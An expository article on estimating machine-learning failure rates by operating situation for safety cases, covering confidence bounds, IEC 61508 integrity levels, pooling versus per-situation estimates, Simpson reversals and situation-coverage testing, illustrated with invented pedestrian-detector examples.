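# Estimating machine learning failure rates by operating situation for safety cases

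## What a failure rate is and what a safety case asks of it

A machine learning component, such as the pedestrian detector in an automated car, is any part of a larger system that learns its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its failure rate is the probability that it fails on an occasion when it must act correctly, and this usually depends on the conditions. A detector that misses very few pedestrians on a clear afternoon may miss many in fog or at night. Engineers who want to rely on the component therefore divide its operation into situations, estimate the failure rate in each, and combine the estimates, weighting each by how often its situation occurs.

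Failure rates by operating situation support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) states that standards and regulations in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control require safety cases, and that the argument holds only within its stated context. If a road-sign detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. On a motorway, the danger may instead come from a sign that the detector reads correctly but puts in the wrong place, so that the car brakes on the main carriageway for a sign that applies only to the exit.

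The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) attributes "significant error rates" to machine learning components, partly because sensors capture the world incompletely and partly because learning from data is inherently statistical. The safety case therefore has to address how often the component fails and whether the rest of the system can cope with failures at that rate.

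### Why deterministic software has a failure probability

A trained network normally returns the same output when given the same image and the same internal state, so if it fails once under those conditions, it will fail every time. This makes it awkward to speak of the probability that it fails. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, classes software errors as "systematic" failures, separate from the random failures of hardware that degrades (IEC, 2022).

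The randomness in a program's failures comes from which inputs it receives. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) defines a fixed function that equals 1 for every input the program handles correctly and 0 for every other input. The inputs come from the world with some probability distribution, and the probability of failure is the chance that the function equals 0 for an input drawn from that distribution. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same definition to an image classifier, whose probability of failure is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong.

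Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. One of its software faults took effect only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds (Schäbe and Braband, 2015, *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*). The fault was always in the software, but whether it caused a failure depended on the typing, so a hospital with faster typists would have had a higher failure rate from identical code.

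### Demands, failures and targets

A failure rate is the number of failures per demand, where a demand is one occasion on which the component must act correctly, such as one pedestrian to detect. Some sources use hours or miles instead of demands. Engineers must also define what counts as a failure. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, observes that a requirement like "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too loose to test. Engineers must specify the distance from which the detector should recognize the pedestrian, how much of the body a parked car may hide, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate before it acts unsafely.

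*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) works through the example of a component that detects stop signs. For safety purposes, the component fails when there is a stop sign and it reports none without marking the answer as doubtful. False alarms don't count, so test images without stop signs are of no use for this estimate. The target is a failure probability below 0.002 per stop sign, shown with 99.99% confidence. Most quantitative targets likewise set a ceiling on the failure rate and a required level of confidence that the true rate is below it.

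The maximum failure rate allowed for a machine learning component comes from the safety requirements of the whole system. Dong and colleagues start with a tolerable accident rate and work down through a fault tree, a diagram of which component failures combine to cause the accident, to a figure for the machine learning component. The tolerable accident rate is partly a matter of policy. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and automated cars are usually compared with human drivers. IEC 61508 grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the bands for functions that act on demand. Level 1 means a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and each further level is ten times stricter. For systems that run continuously, HSE, Britain's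 workplace safety regulator, sets the lowest rate a developer may claim at one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

### The overall rate as a weighted sum

A situation is one of a set of non-overlapping classes of operating conditions, such as rain at night. The operational profile is the share of demands that falls in each situation during real use; *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) writes it as a list of probabilities, one for each part of the input space. Together, the situations should cover the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the developer means the system to operate, such as motorways in daylight and good weather. Operation outside the ODD is called out-of-scope operation. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a car that crosses into France with a sign detector tested for German roads.

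With these terms the central formula is short:

overall failure rate = sum over all situations of (share of demands in the situation) × (failure rate in the situation)

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) uses it for nuclear protection systems, which shut a reactor down when temperature, pressure or neutron flux leaves the safe range. The situations in the paper are the kinds of plant incident that can require a shutdown.

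Take an invented pedestrian detector with three situations. Daylight supplies 80% of demands and the detector misses 0.05% of them; dry nights supply 17%, with 0.2% missed; rainy nights supply 3%, with 2% missed. The overall rate is 0.04% + 0.034% + 0.06%, or about 0.13%. Rainy nights make up a thirtieth of the demands and nearly half of the failures. Now move the car to a wetter city, where rainy nights supply 10% of demands and daylight 73%. The overall rate doubles to 0.27%, which would break a target of 0.2%, although the detector is exactly as good as before in every situation. (This is one of several ways in which an average can mislead.)

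### Two estimates from a count of demands

Suppose the component meets *n* independent demands and fails on none. Its failure rate need not be zero, since a component with a small enough rate would often get through such a run. If the rate were *q*, the chance of a clean run would be (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The upper confidence bound is the value of *q* at which that chance has dropped to some small number α:

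(1 − *q*)ⁿ = α

Higher rates would make the failure-free run even less likely, so the assessor rules them out with confidence 1 − α. For small *q*, the solution is close to *q* = ln(1/α)/*n*. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so supporting a claimed failure rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 failure-free demands (exactly 2,995). The table lists the upper limit of each SIL band and the number of failure-free demands that Ladkin and Littlewood give for it.

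| Safety integrity level | Failure probability must be below | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Clean demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

Bishop and Povyakalo report that engineers at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England tested the computer-based protection system with 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim that it fails on no more than 1 in 1,000. If the system handles all 5,000 without a failure, the formula gives a little over 99% confidence in that claim.

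Machine learning components seldom get through a test of any length without failing, but the same reasoning extends to tests with failures. The assessor finds the failure rate at which the probability of seeing that many failures or fewer is α. With one failure, the number of demands needed to support the 0.1% claim at 95% confidence rises from about 3,000 to about 4,700. In the stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues calculate that a test on 100,000 images supports the 0.2% target only if the component misses fewer than 149 signs. The observed rate has to stay below 0.15%, rather than 0.2%, because the example requires 99.99% confidence.

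Confidence here describes the method. In repeated sampling, a 95% bound lies above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. Ladkin and Littlewood describe it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its target. Strictly, that is a different claim and requires a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a probability distribution over the unknown failure rate (the prior) and updates it with the evidence.

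The convenient prior is a Beta distribution, which is defined between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, *a* and *b*. After *f* failures and *s* successes, Beta(*a*, *b*) becomes Beta(*a* + *f*, *b* + *s*), with mean (*a* + *f*)/(*a* + *b* + *f* + *s*). Under Beta(1, 1), every failure rate is equally plausible. After 3,000 successes and no failures, this prior becomes Beta(1, 3001), which has a mean of about 0.033% and puts 95% of its probability below 0.1%, in almost exact agreement with the confidence bound.

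The two methods give different results when the prior carries information. An assessor who starts with Beta(1, 1001) in effect credits the component with 1,000 successes before testing, and needs only 2,000 real ones to reach the same 0.1%. That may be reasonable if an earlier version of the component has a good record in similar conditions, but someone has to defend it in the safety case. Dong and colleagues doubt that the necessary prior knowledge is easy to get for machine learning, because there are so many possible inputs and a small change in one can flip the output.

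### The assumptions behind the arithmetic

IEC 61508 attaches five assumptions to statistical testing of this kind, which Bishop and Povyakalo list:

1. The test demands have the same distribution as the demands in operation.
2. The test runs are independent: whatever makes one of them fail has no bearing on the others.
3. The testers have a reliable way of noticing every failure.
4. There are more than 100 tests.
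5. No failure occurs in any of them.

A reactor protection system easily meets most of these conditions. It resets after each shutdown, so one run doesn't affect the next, and the correct response is easy to know because every simulated incident should end in a shutdown. The conditions are harder to meet for road perception. Two hundred video frames of one pedestrian are much closer to one demand than to two hundred. If the people who labelled the test images overlooked a pedestrian, the detector can overlook the same one and nobody will record a failure. When independence is in doubt, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a theorem that yields a conservative confidence from failure-free tests, which assessors can use to check how much their conclusion depends on assuming independence.

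The first assumption causes the most trouble. The pooled estimate (all failures divided by all demands) can be used as the overall failure rate only if the test profile, meaning the share of test demands in each situation, matches the operational profile. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the input distributions be identical, not merely similar. They imagine software with a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on and in which the software no longer performs its critical function. The operating history contains no such combination. A new customer's inputs match that history except that they occasionally include this combination, and the software fails each time. Burton holds that nobody can fully know the input distribution for something as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. Estimating the failure rate separately for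 each situation relaxes the assumption somewhat, since the shares may then differ between test and operation as long as the demands within each situation are alike.

### Evidence from the field

Field data are attractive here because real use supplies its own operational profile. Engineers can collect them before trusting the component by running it in shadow mode, where its outputs are recorded but control nothing. For example, a new pedestrian detector can run in shadow mode while a human or an older system drives. Somebody still has to establish afterwards what was really on the road, and the record cannot show what would have happened if the component had been in control.

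A developer can also cite a product's past service as evidence. IEC 61508 calls this argument "proven in use", and *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of safety arguments, notes that several standards recommend field monitoring to gather the statistics for it. Schäbe and Braband require that the past environment be representative of the new one, that the operator observe and record every failure, and that the operator record all time in use. A component usually counts as a different component after a bug fix.

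Schäbe and Braband use the Ariane 5 rocket to show that a good record in one environment may not carry over to another. Its designers reused a guidance subsystem from Ariane 4 and cut back on testing because it had worked well there. Ariane 5 had greater sideways acceleration, which pushed a value out of range and crashed the software on the first flight in 1996. The Therac-25 radiation therapy machines show that a flawless record can also be too short. Even counting each treatment as a full hour of operation, Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had accumulated about 50,000 flawless hours by the day before the first accident, while the lowest integrity level would have required 300,000.

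Developers nonetheless like to put their operating hours into the formula, and the standard has done little to prevent this. Ladkin (2016), in a talk on the same work, called part of the standard's guidance "woefully misleading" for suggesting that the method suits operating systems especially well. He thought the method sound for something like a reactor shutdown that must work 999 times in 1,000. IEC closed voting on a third edition, which has a revised annex on proven in use, on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

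Showing that a failure rate is very low can take an impractical amount of evidence. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to automated cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a rate no worse than that with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries were about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate was no worse than that of American drivers.

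The fleet dates from 2016, when Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. A larger fleet would cover the distance sooner, but the miles can justify a release only if they are driven before it. Under Schäbe and Braband's rule, a software update that fixes a bug also resets the count to zero.

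## When one overall failure rate is enough and when it misleads

A single failure rate pooled over all miles is sound when the test profile matches the operational profile, even though some miles are riskier than others. The RAND calculation gives every mile the same weight, whether the car drives it on an empty motorway or in a snowbound town. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, calls it "clearly implausible" that all miles carry the same risk, and also doubts, with good reason, that the two profiles will match.

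### Why pooling a mixture can be sound

Ladkin (2015), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, answers a reliability expert who had told a German standards committee that the demand counts in IEC 61508 hold only if every input is equally likely. Ladkin imagines an urn containing one ball for each run of the program, labelled with the input and coloured white if the program succeeded or black if it failed. Common inputs therefore appear on more balls than rare ones. Someone draws balls at random, returning each one and stirring the urn before the next draw. The chance of drawing a black ball is the share of black balls in the urn, and someone who sees a long run of white balls can draw conclusions about that share without reading the labels. The same holds if the labels give situations, such as fog or rain at night, instead of inputs.

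Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, says that the success-or-failure model works only if every trial has the same probability of success. A pedestrian detector can meet this condition, even though it does worse on rainy nights than on clear days, if drawing the situation counts as part of the trial. Every trial then has the same failure probability, which is the average of the failure rates in each situation, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

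Take an invented detector that engineers have tested on 100,000 pedestrians. The last column gives the mix it will meet in a second city.

| Situation | Demands | Failures | Failure rate | Share of test | Share in second city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80,000 | 40 | 0.05% | 80% | 40% |
| Clear night | 15,000 | 45 | 0.3% | 15% | 30% |
| Rain at night | 4,900 | 98 | 2% | 4.9% | 25% |
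| Fog | 100 | 5 | 5% | 0.1% | 5% |
| All | 100,000 | 188 | 0.188% | 100% | 100% |

The pooled estimate is 0.188%, with a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.212%. One might worry that the mixture makes the number of failures more erratic than the simple formula allows, which would make this bound too low. It doesn't. Write *w* for the share of demands in a situation, *p* for the failure rate there and *P* for the overall rate. Then

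sum of *w* × *p*(1 − *p*) + sum of *w* × (*p* − *P*)² = *P*(1 − *P*)

The first sum is the average variance within situations, and the second is the variance between them. The first equals *P* minus the sum of *wp*², and the second equals the sum of *wp*² minus *P*², so the sum of *wp*² cancels and the total is *P* minus *P*². If the table's rates are the true ones, the two parts are 0.001856 and 0.000020. They add up to 0.001876, which is also the variance for a detector that misses 0.188% of pedestrians in every kind of weather. Someone who saw only the sequence of hits and misses could not tell the two detectors apart, and a bound that is valid for one is valid for the other.

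The narrow range around a pooled estimate is valid for the average failure rate even when conditions vary from one demand to the next, as long as the proportions of the different conditions stay constant and demands are drawn independently. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), which presents a method for estimating performance situation by situation, objects that the range implicitly assumes constant operating conditions, but this is too strict for the average.

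Testers often fix the number of demands in each situation beforehand. Only the first sum then contributes, and the failure count varies slightly less than the formula gives. *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (Hoeffding, 1956) shows that, for a given average success rate, the variance is greatest when all trials have the same probability of success. In a failure-free test, the probability of seeing no failures is the product of the trials' success probabilities, which for a given average is largest when they are equal. The pooled bound is therefore conservative, provided that the testers fixed the numbers in the operational proportions.

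Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept a constant failure probability per mile as a workable approximation when a car is in its final version and its surroundings don't change. They suggest that the approximation might even hold after some retraining. If a simple safety monitor, built without machine learning, catches most of the errors and stops the car, the accident rate of the whole car may barely change when the learned parts do. When a component is thoroughly retrained or the car moves to another country, Zhao and colleagues treat the old and new failure rates as two separate unknowns.

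### When the mix changes

In the second city, the detector's overall rate is 0.02% + 0.09% + 0.50% + 0.25%, or 0.86%, about 4.6 times the pooled estimate. The bound of 0.212% is still correct for the old mix, but it does not apply to the new one.

A much smaller shift can also push the failure rate above its target. Suppose the target is 0.25%, which the detector meets comfortably in its test. If 1.3% of all demands move from clear days into fog, the rate rises above 0.25%, because a miss is a hundred times as likely in fog. An engineer who checks only that the test and operational profiles look broadly similar would probably overlook a difference of that size.

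The overall failure rate always lies between the lowest and highest of the situation rates, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) notes for averages of this kind. For this detector, it could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%, depending on the mix of situations. But if engineers can show that a component meets its target even in the worst situation, it meets the target under every possible profile, so they don't need to know how often each situation occurs.

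The mix of operating situations can also change in a way nobody thought to record. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that its software did not use GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Its operating history might have covered every kind of weather and traffic, but only periods when GPS was available.

A program that crashes on 29 February is a simpler example of the same problem. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then crash on 29 February 2020. Daniels and Tudor, two critics of statistical evaluation, offered this as evidence that the method is flawed. Ladkin replies that the date is an input to the program, and that such a statistical model doesn't usually give any confidence about inputs the program has never received. The reply is fair, but it causes more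 difficulty for a camera-based pedestrian detector than for a reactor shutdown system, because the detector hardly ever receives the same image twice. The statistical argument for the detector therefore depends entirely on new images coming from the same distribution as the old ones.

Testers sometimes change the mix of situations on purpose. In scenario-based testing, engineers construct situations, such as a child running out from behind a bus, instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) defines the failure probability for a scenario drawn at random from the operational distribution. If the engineers have favoured hard scenarios, the proportion that the car fails isn't an estimate of that probability and will usually be too high. These tests may still be an excellent way to find faults.

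Popov shows that pooling miles from different operating conditions can raise confidence in safety when a calculation by condition would lower it. He imagines five identical cars that each drive 100 miles without an accident, in five operating conditions with different assumed risks. The assessor initially expects a tenth of all miles to fall in the most dangerous condition, but 127 of the 500 miles do. The pooled calculation uses only the total of 500 accident-free miles, so the assessor's confidence that the accident rate is below 0.2% per mile rises from 41% to 56%. In the calculation by condition, the estimated risk in each condition also falls a little, but the most dangerous condition now has more than twice its former weight, so confidence drops to 36%.

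It is odd for an assessor to become more pessimistic after 500 miles without an accident, and the result depends on what those miles represent. Popov uses them as evidence of where the cars will drive in future. If the engineers had deliberately sent the cars to difficult roads, the miles would be poor evidence of that, and confidence would have fallen only because of the test plan. Popov says himself that the example is contrived, but neither caveat affects his more general point that pooling in effect treats accident-free miles in one condition as though the car had also driven them in all the others.

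Even if the mix of situations stays the same, the upper bound can be too low when conditions arrive in long spells, as weather does. Suppose the 100,000 demands came in 1,000 blocks of 100, each from a single drive in a single situation. The variance between situations then counts 100 times as much, because all the demands in a block share a situation. Its share of the total variance rises from about 1% to more than half, and the 100,000 demands give only as much information as about 48,500 independent ones. In this example the upper bound rises only from about 0.21% to 0.22%, but longer blocks would raise it further. The fog figure would also come from a single drive.

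### How the better system can look worse

Changes of mix cause particular trouble in comparisons. Two developers each report results for 100,000 demands:

| System | Day demands | Day failure rate | Night demands | Night failure rate | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% | 0.19% |
| B | 30,000 | 0.08% | 70,000 | 0.8% | 0.584% |

System B fails less often than system A both by day and by night, but its overall failure rate is three times as high because 70% of its demands came at night, compared with 10% of A's. Statisticians call this a Simpson reversal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a real example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when a larger proportion of known patients died in Italy than in China, even though the proportion was higher in China in every age group.

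Applying the same mix of situations to both systems fixes this. With A's mix, B's overall rate would be 0.152% and A's 0.19%. With B's mix, B's would be 0.584% and A's 0.73%. B's overall rate is a fifth lower under any shared mix because its rate is a fifth lower in both situations. Even with different mixes, the ranking cannot reverse if one system's failure rate in its worst situation is lower than the other's in its best, but few real systems differ by that much.

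The encyclopedia cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman that put the chance of a reversal at no more than about 3% in randomly generated tables, but developers don't choose their routes at random. A company whose cars handle darkness well has good reason to run them at night, while a weaker competitor keeps to sunny days, and this pattern produces reversals.

Splitting the results by situation doesn't settle every comparison either. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that comparisons between subgroups can mislead when the populations differ in other ways, and recommends evaluation methods that control for those differences. For example, if most of A's night demands came from lit city streets and most of B's from country lanes, "night" is too coarse a class and B's advantage is larger than it looks. The opposite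 is equally possible, and a finer division could then reverse the result again.

### Unequal harm and unequal exposure

Failure rates count every miss equally, even though a miss can do more harm in some situations than in others. Braking distances are longer on a wet road, so a pedestrian whom the detector misses at first is more likely to be hit, or to be hit harder, in the rain. Suppose that the average harm from a miss is 1 unit on a clear day, 2 on a clear night, 5 in rain at night and 10 in fog. The 188 misses then cause 40 + 90 + 490 + 50 = 670 units of harm. An analyst who used the pooled rate and the average severity across all demands, 1.355, would estimate only 188 × 1.355 ≈ 255 units. This estimate is too low because the situations with the most misses per demand are also those where a miss does the most harm.

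A software update could lower the pooled failure rate and still increase harm. If it removed 30 misses on clear days and added 20 in rain at night, the pooled rate would fall from 0.188% to 0.178%, while the harm would rise from 670 units to 740. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends that comparisons with human drivers cover major injuries, minor injuries and perhaps property damage as well as deaths. Tracking a separate rate for each outcome would help identify some of these cases.

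A fleet average also may not describe any vehicle in the fleet. In Popov's example, one car drove 7 of its 100 miles in the most dangerous condition and another drove 45. Under his initial assumptions about risk, the second car's expected accident rate is twice the first's, although both are the same model and run the same software. He accepts that a manufacturer may be justified in ignoring changes of profile across a large fleet whose average mix of conditions stays stable. He doesn't expect that stability early in a deployment, when the fleet is small and its routes are still changing.

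The pedestrian detector gives a similar result. In a delivery van that works only on fog-free nights, with rain as common as in the test, it would miss 143 of every 19,900 pedestrians, or 0.72%. That is nearly four times the pooled rate, and people who walk home from late shifts bear the extra risk. Statistics can't settle whether this is acceptable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists equity and the transfer of risk from one group to another among the things a net comparison with human drivers leaves out. Engineers can write some of this into the requirements. Burton mentions limits on successive errors and an equal distribution of errors across classes of input, alongside a target for the average.

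### What an average can settle

An overall rate is the right figure for questions about totals. If the mix of situations stays the same, a fleet that encounters ten million pedestrians a year can be expected to miss about 18,800 of them. An insurer needs a number like this, and so does a regulator who wants to know whether replacing human drivers would reduce injuries across a city.

A safety case usually also has to show that the component is acceptable in each situation where it has permission to operate, and the overall rate is a weak guide to that. The failure rate in a situation can't exceed the overall rate divided by the situation's share of demands, because that situation alone would then produce too many failures. With an overall rate of 0.188%, the clear-day rate can be no higher than 0.235%, which is reassuring, but the rate in rain at night could be as high as 3.8%. For fog, with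 a thousandth of the demands, the limit is above 100%, so a detector could miss every pedestrian in fog and still have the same overall rate.

The average also doesn't help much in deciding where to let the car drive. Removing fog from the operational design domain would lower the overall failure rate only from 0.188% to 0.183%, but it would keep the car out of conditions in which its detector misses one in twenty pedestrians. Such gaps occur in practice. Herd and colleagues tested a detector that found 65% of people overall but an estimated 25% in fog at dawn or dusk. Waymo (2025), which runs driverless taxis, uses twelve separate criteria to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and says the industry has no consensus on how to make that decision.

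### A checklist for using a pooled figure

One overall failure rate is enough if the assessor can answer yes to all of these questions. If any answer is no, the assessor has reason to estimate the failure rate by situation or to narrow the claim.

1. Is the claim only about the average or the total number of failures, with no promise about particular situations, vehicles or groups of people?
2. Do records show that the test demands came in the same mix as future demands will? If not, does the component meet its target even in its worst permitted situation?
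3. Did the test include enough separate drives, days and spells of bad weather, and does the bound allow for demands that share the same conditions?
4. Does a failure do roughly the same harm in every situation, or has the assessor weighted the failures by harm?
5. If the figure is part of a comparison, do both systems' results refer to the same mix?
6. Are the component, its sensors and the safety monitors around it the same as in the test?

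## Dividing operation into situations

Engineers can sort the same test demands by weather, road type, distance to the pedestrian or the state of the camera lens, and each choice gives a different set of failure rates. Some of these divisions are far more useful in a safety case than others.

### What a usable division needs

A division should have no overlaps and no gaps. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, define a partition as a set of disjoint classes that together cover every input. Tags such as "rain" and "night" don't form a partition, because a demand can carry both, and a failure on a rainy night would then count twice in the weighted sum. One fix is to use separate classes for rainy days, dry nights and rainy nights. An "other" class covers the remaining demands, but if it contains many of them, the list of situations is incomplete.

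The failure rate should also be roughly constant within each cell. Hamlet and Taylor describe an ideal in which all inputs in a class succeed or all fail, so one test is enough for the whole class. They point out that a tester who could establish this would already have a proof and wouldn't need the test. Estimating a failure rate requires only that the rate not depend on any condition whose frequency within the cell may change. The hypothetical detector from the previous section missed 98 of 4,900 pedestrians in rain at night, or 2%. Suppose that 3,900 of them were on lit streets, where it missed 39 (1%), and 1,000 were on unlit streets, where it missed 59 (5.9%). The 2% then holds only for routes where the same share of pedestrians is on lit streets.

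It must be possible to label situations reliably, both in the test and in operation. "More than 4 mm of rain per hour" is a better label than "heavy rain" because two people with the same rain gauge will agree on it. Wrong labels make cells look more alike than they are. The label must also come from a source other than the component under test, since a detector that misses a pedestrian provides no record of how far away the pedestrian was.

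### How finely to divide

Finer cells separate situations with different failure rates, such as lit and unlit streets, but leave less data in each cell. Ten conditions with three values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cells. Supporting a failure rate below 0.1% in one cell with 95% confidence takes 2,995 failure-free demands, so doing this for every cell takes about 177 million, if the demands are spread evenly. An eleventh condition with three values would triple that total.

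The same loss occurs with much smaller divisions. The invented detector missed 5 of 100 pedestrians in fog, which gives a 95% upper bound of 10.2% on its miss rate. If engineers split these pedestrians into 50 seen by day, with 2 misses, and 50 by night, with 3, the bounds rise to 12.1% and 14.8%, and the engineers learn almost nothing about whether the detector performs worse in fog at night than by day.

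Camera faults alone can produce an unmanageable number of cells. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, sort faults such as lens scratches, ageing electronics and low light into five groups. They give each fault two or three states and remove combinations that cannot occur, which leaves five tables with 252 rows in total. The rows overlap because faults in different tables, such as a scratched lens and low light, can occur together. Crossing the five tables would remove the overlaps but give about 80.6 million cells. The paper leaves the choice of which rows to test first to future work.

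One compromise is to check only a few conditions at a time. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) consider testing every real-world situation infeasible and use k-projection coverage, which measures how many combinations of *k* conditions the test images contain. With ten three-valued conditions, there are only 405 combinations of two, and 27 well-chosen images can contain them all. Using the measure to choose new images can produce unlikely suggestions, such as a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow, so engineers still have to filter them by likelihood. Covering all pairs is a good way to find weaknesses, but the pairs can't serve as cells in the weighted sum because each image belongs to 45 of them.

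### Situations described by experts

Most divisions start from the operational design domain. A taxonomy arranges the domain's conditions as a tree, from "weather" down to "light rain". An ontology also records how the entries relate, for example that a parked van can hide a pedestrian, and some ontologies attach probabilities. The National Academies want public datasets for safety-critical learning to come divided into scenarios, with the severity of possible harm stated for each.

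Researchers at the University of York have used such lists to build a test measure called situation coverage. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) explains the reason for it. If a robot car has no logic for overtaking an over-wide vehicle and no written requirement to do so, tests that aim to exercise all the code or all the requirements will never lead anyone to try that manoeuvre, but a list of situations may.

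*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a version in which a program counts how often it has generated each situation and steers the next batch of simulated tests towards those it has generated least often. Once it has covered every situation, it aims for an equal number of tests in each.

Coverage measures how much of the list the tests have reached, not the failure rate. If a component passes one test in each of 16 situations, coverage is 100%, but the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate in any single situation is 95%, because a component that fails 19 times in 20 would still pass one test in 20. The bound on the equally weighted average over all 16 situations is 17%. Running equal numbers of tests in each situation also distorts the pooled estimate. If the invented detector met equal numbers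 of pedestrians on clear days, on clear nights, on rainy nights and in fog, it would miss about 1.84% of them, nearly ten times its overall rate of 0.188%.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) adds failure probabilities to the grid. Its example is a warehouse vehicle with four yes/no conditions: whether it is passing through a door, and whether an obstacle, a person or another vehicle is present. For each of the 16 situations, the paper estimates the chance of failing and the chance of moving to each of the other situations in the next step. The vehicle fails in 1% of steps with nothing around, 7% with a person nearby and 7.6% with another vehicle nearby. A model-checking program then calculates the probability of reaching a failure from any starting situation. Unlike a plain table, this accounts for the fact that a safe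 situation can be one step away from a dangerous one. However, the method drops any situation that testers never observed, and the paper acknowledges that these may be the rare and critical ones.

### When dividing adds confidence

Hamlet and Taylor asked whether tests spread over the classes of a partition reveal more failures than the same number of tests drawn at random from normal use. The most favourable case for partitions has *K* equally common classes, one test in each, and all the failures in one class. If the overall failure rate is θ, the failing class has failure rate *K*θ, which is also the chance that the partition test finds a failure. *K* random tests find one with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ᴷ. With 50 classes and a failure rate of 1%, the chance is 50% for partition testing and 39% for random testing. In this case, random testing always has at least about 63% of partition testing's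 chance of finding a failure, and at the low failure rates of finished software the two methods are nearly equal unless there are very many classes.

Simulations with classes of unequal size gave similar results. In one, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 tests spread over the classes. Making the classes more homogeneous improved partition testing surprisingly little. Partition testing gained more when one class had a high failure rate and was seldom reached in normal use. Random testing was then 77% as effective as partition testing. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that testers should base their classes on where they already expect trouble, such as code by the least experienced programmer on the project, and concentrate their tests there.

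Confidence in the overall failure rate depends far more on the number of tests than on how cleverly operation is divided. Showing with 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million runs takes about 4.6 million failure-free random tests. One failure-free test in each of 100 classes shows only that it fails less than about once in 25 runs.

Dividing operation into situations is still worthwhile because the failure rates remain valid when the mix of situations changes, and because testers can target rare conditions that random sampling would almost never reach. Hamlet and Taylor consider partition testing the only way to look for catastrophic failures that are too infrequent to appear before it is too late.

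### Situations learned from data

Experts list the conditions that people find difficult, but a trained network may have trouble with different ones. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, give the example of an image recognition network that labelled street art on a building as a bus. They warn that fog or rain may not be as hard for a network as for a person, and that a detailed human description of the operating domain can create false confidence. They would rather probe the network to find its real limits, but say they don't know how feasible this is.

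A decision tree can find some of these limits from test results. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, use one in their "uncertainty wrappers", which estimate the chance that each output of a component is wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes the procedure. Engineers list factors that may matter, such as rain or a dirty lens. For each test input, they record these factors and whether the component was right. An algorithm repeatedly splits the inputs on the factor that best separates right answers from wrong ones. The final groups, or leaves, are the situations, and they cannot overlap or leave gaps. The engineers then pass new, representative data through the finished tree and calculate an upper bound on the error rate in each leaf.

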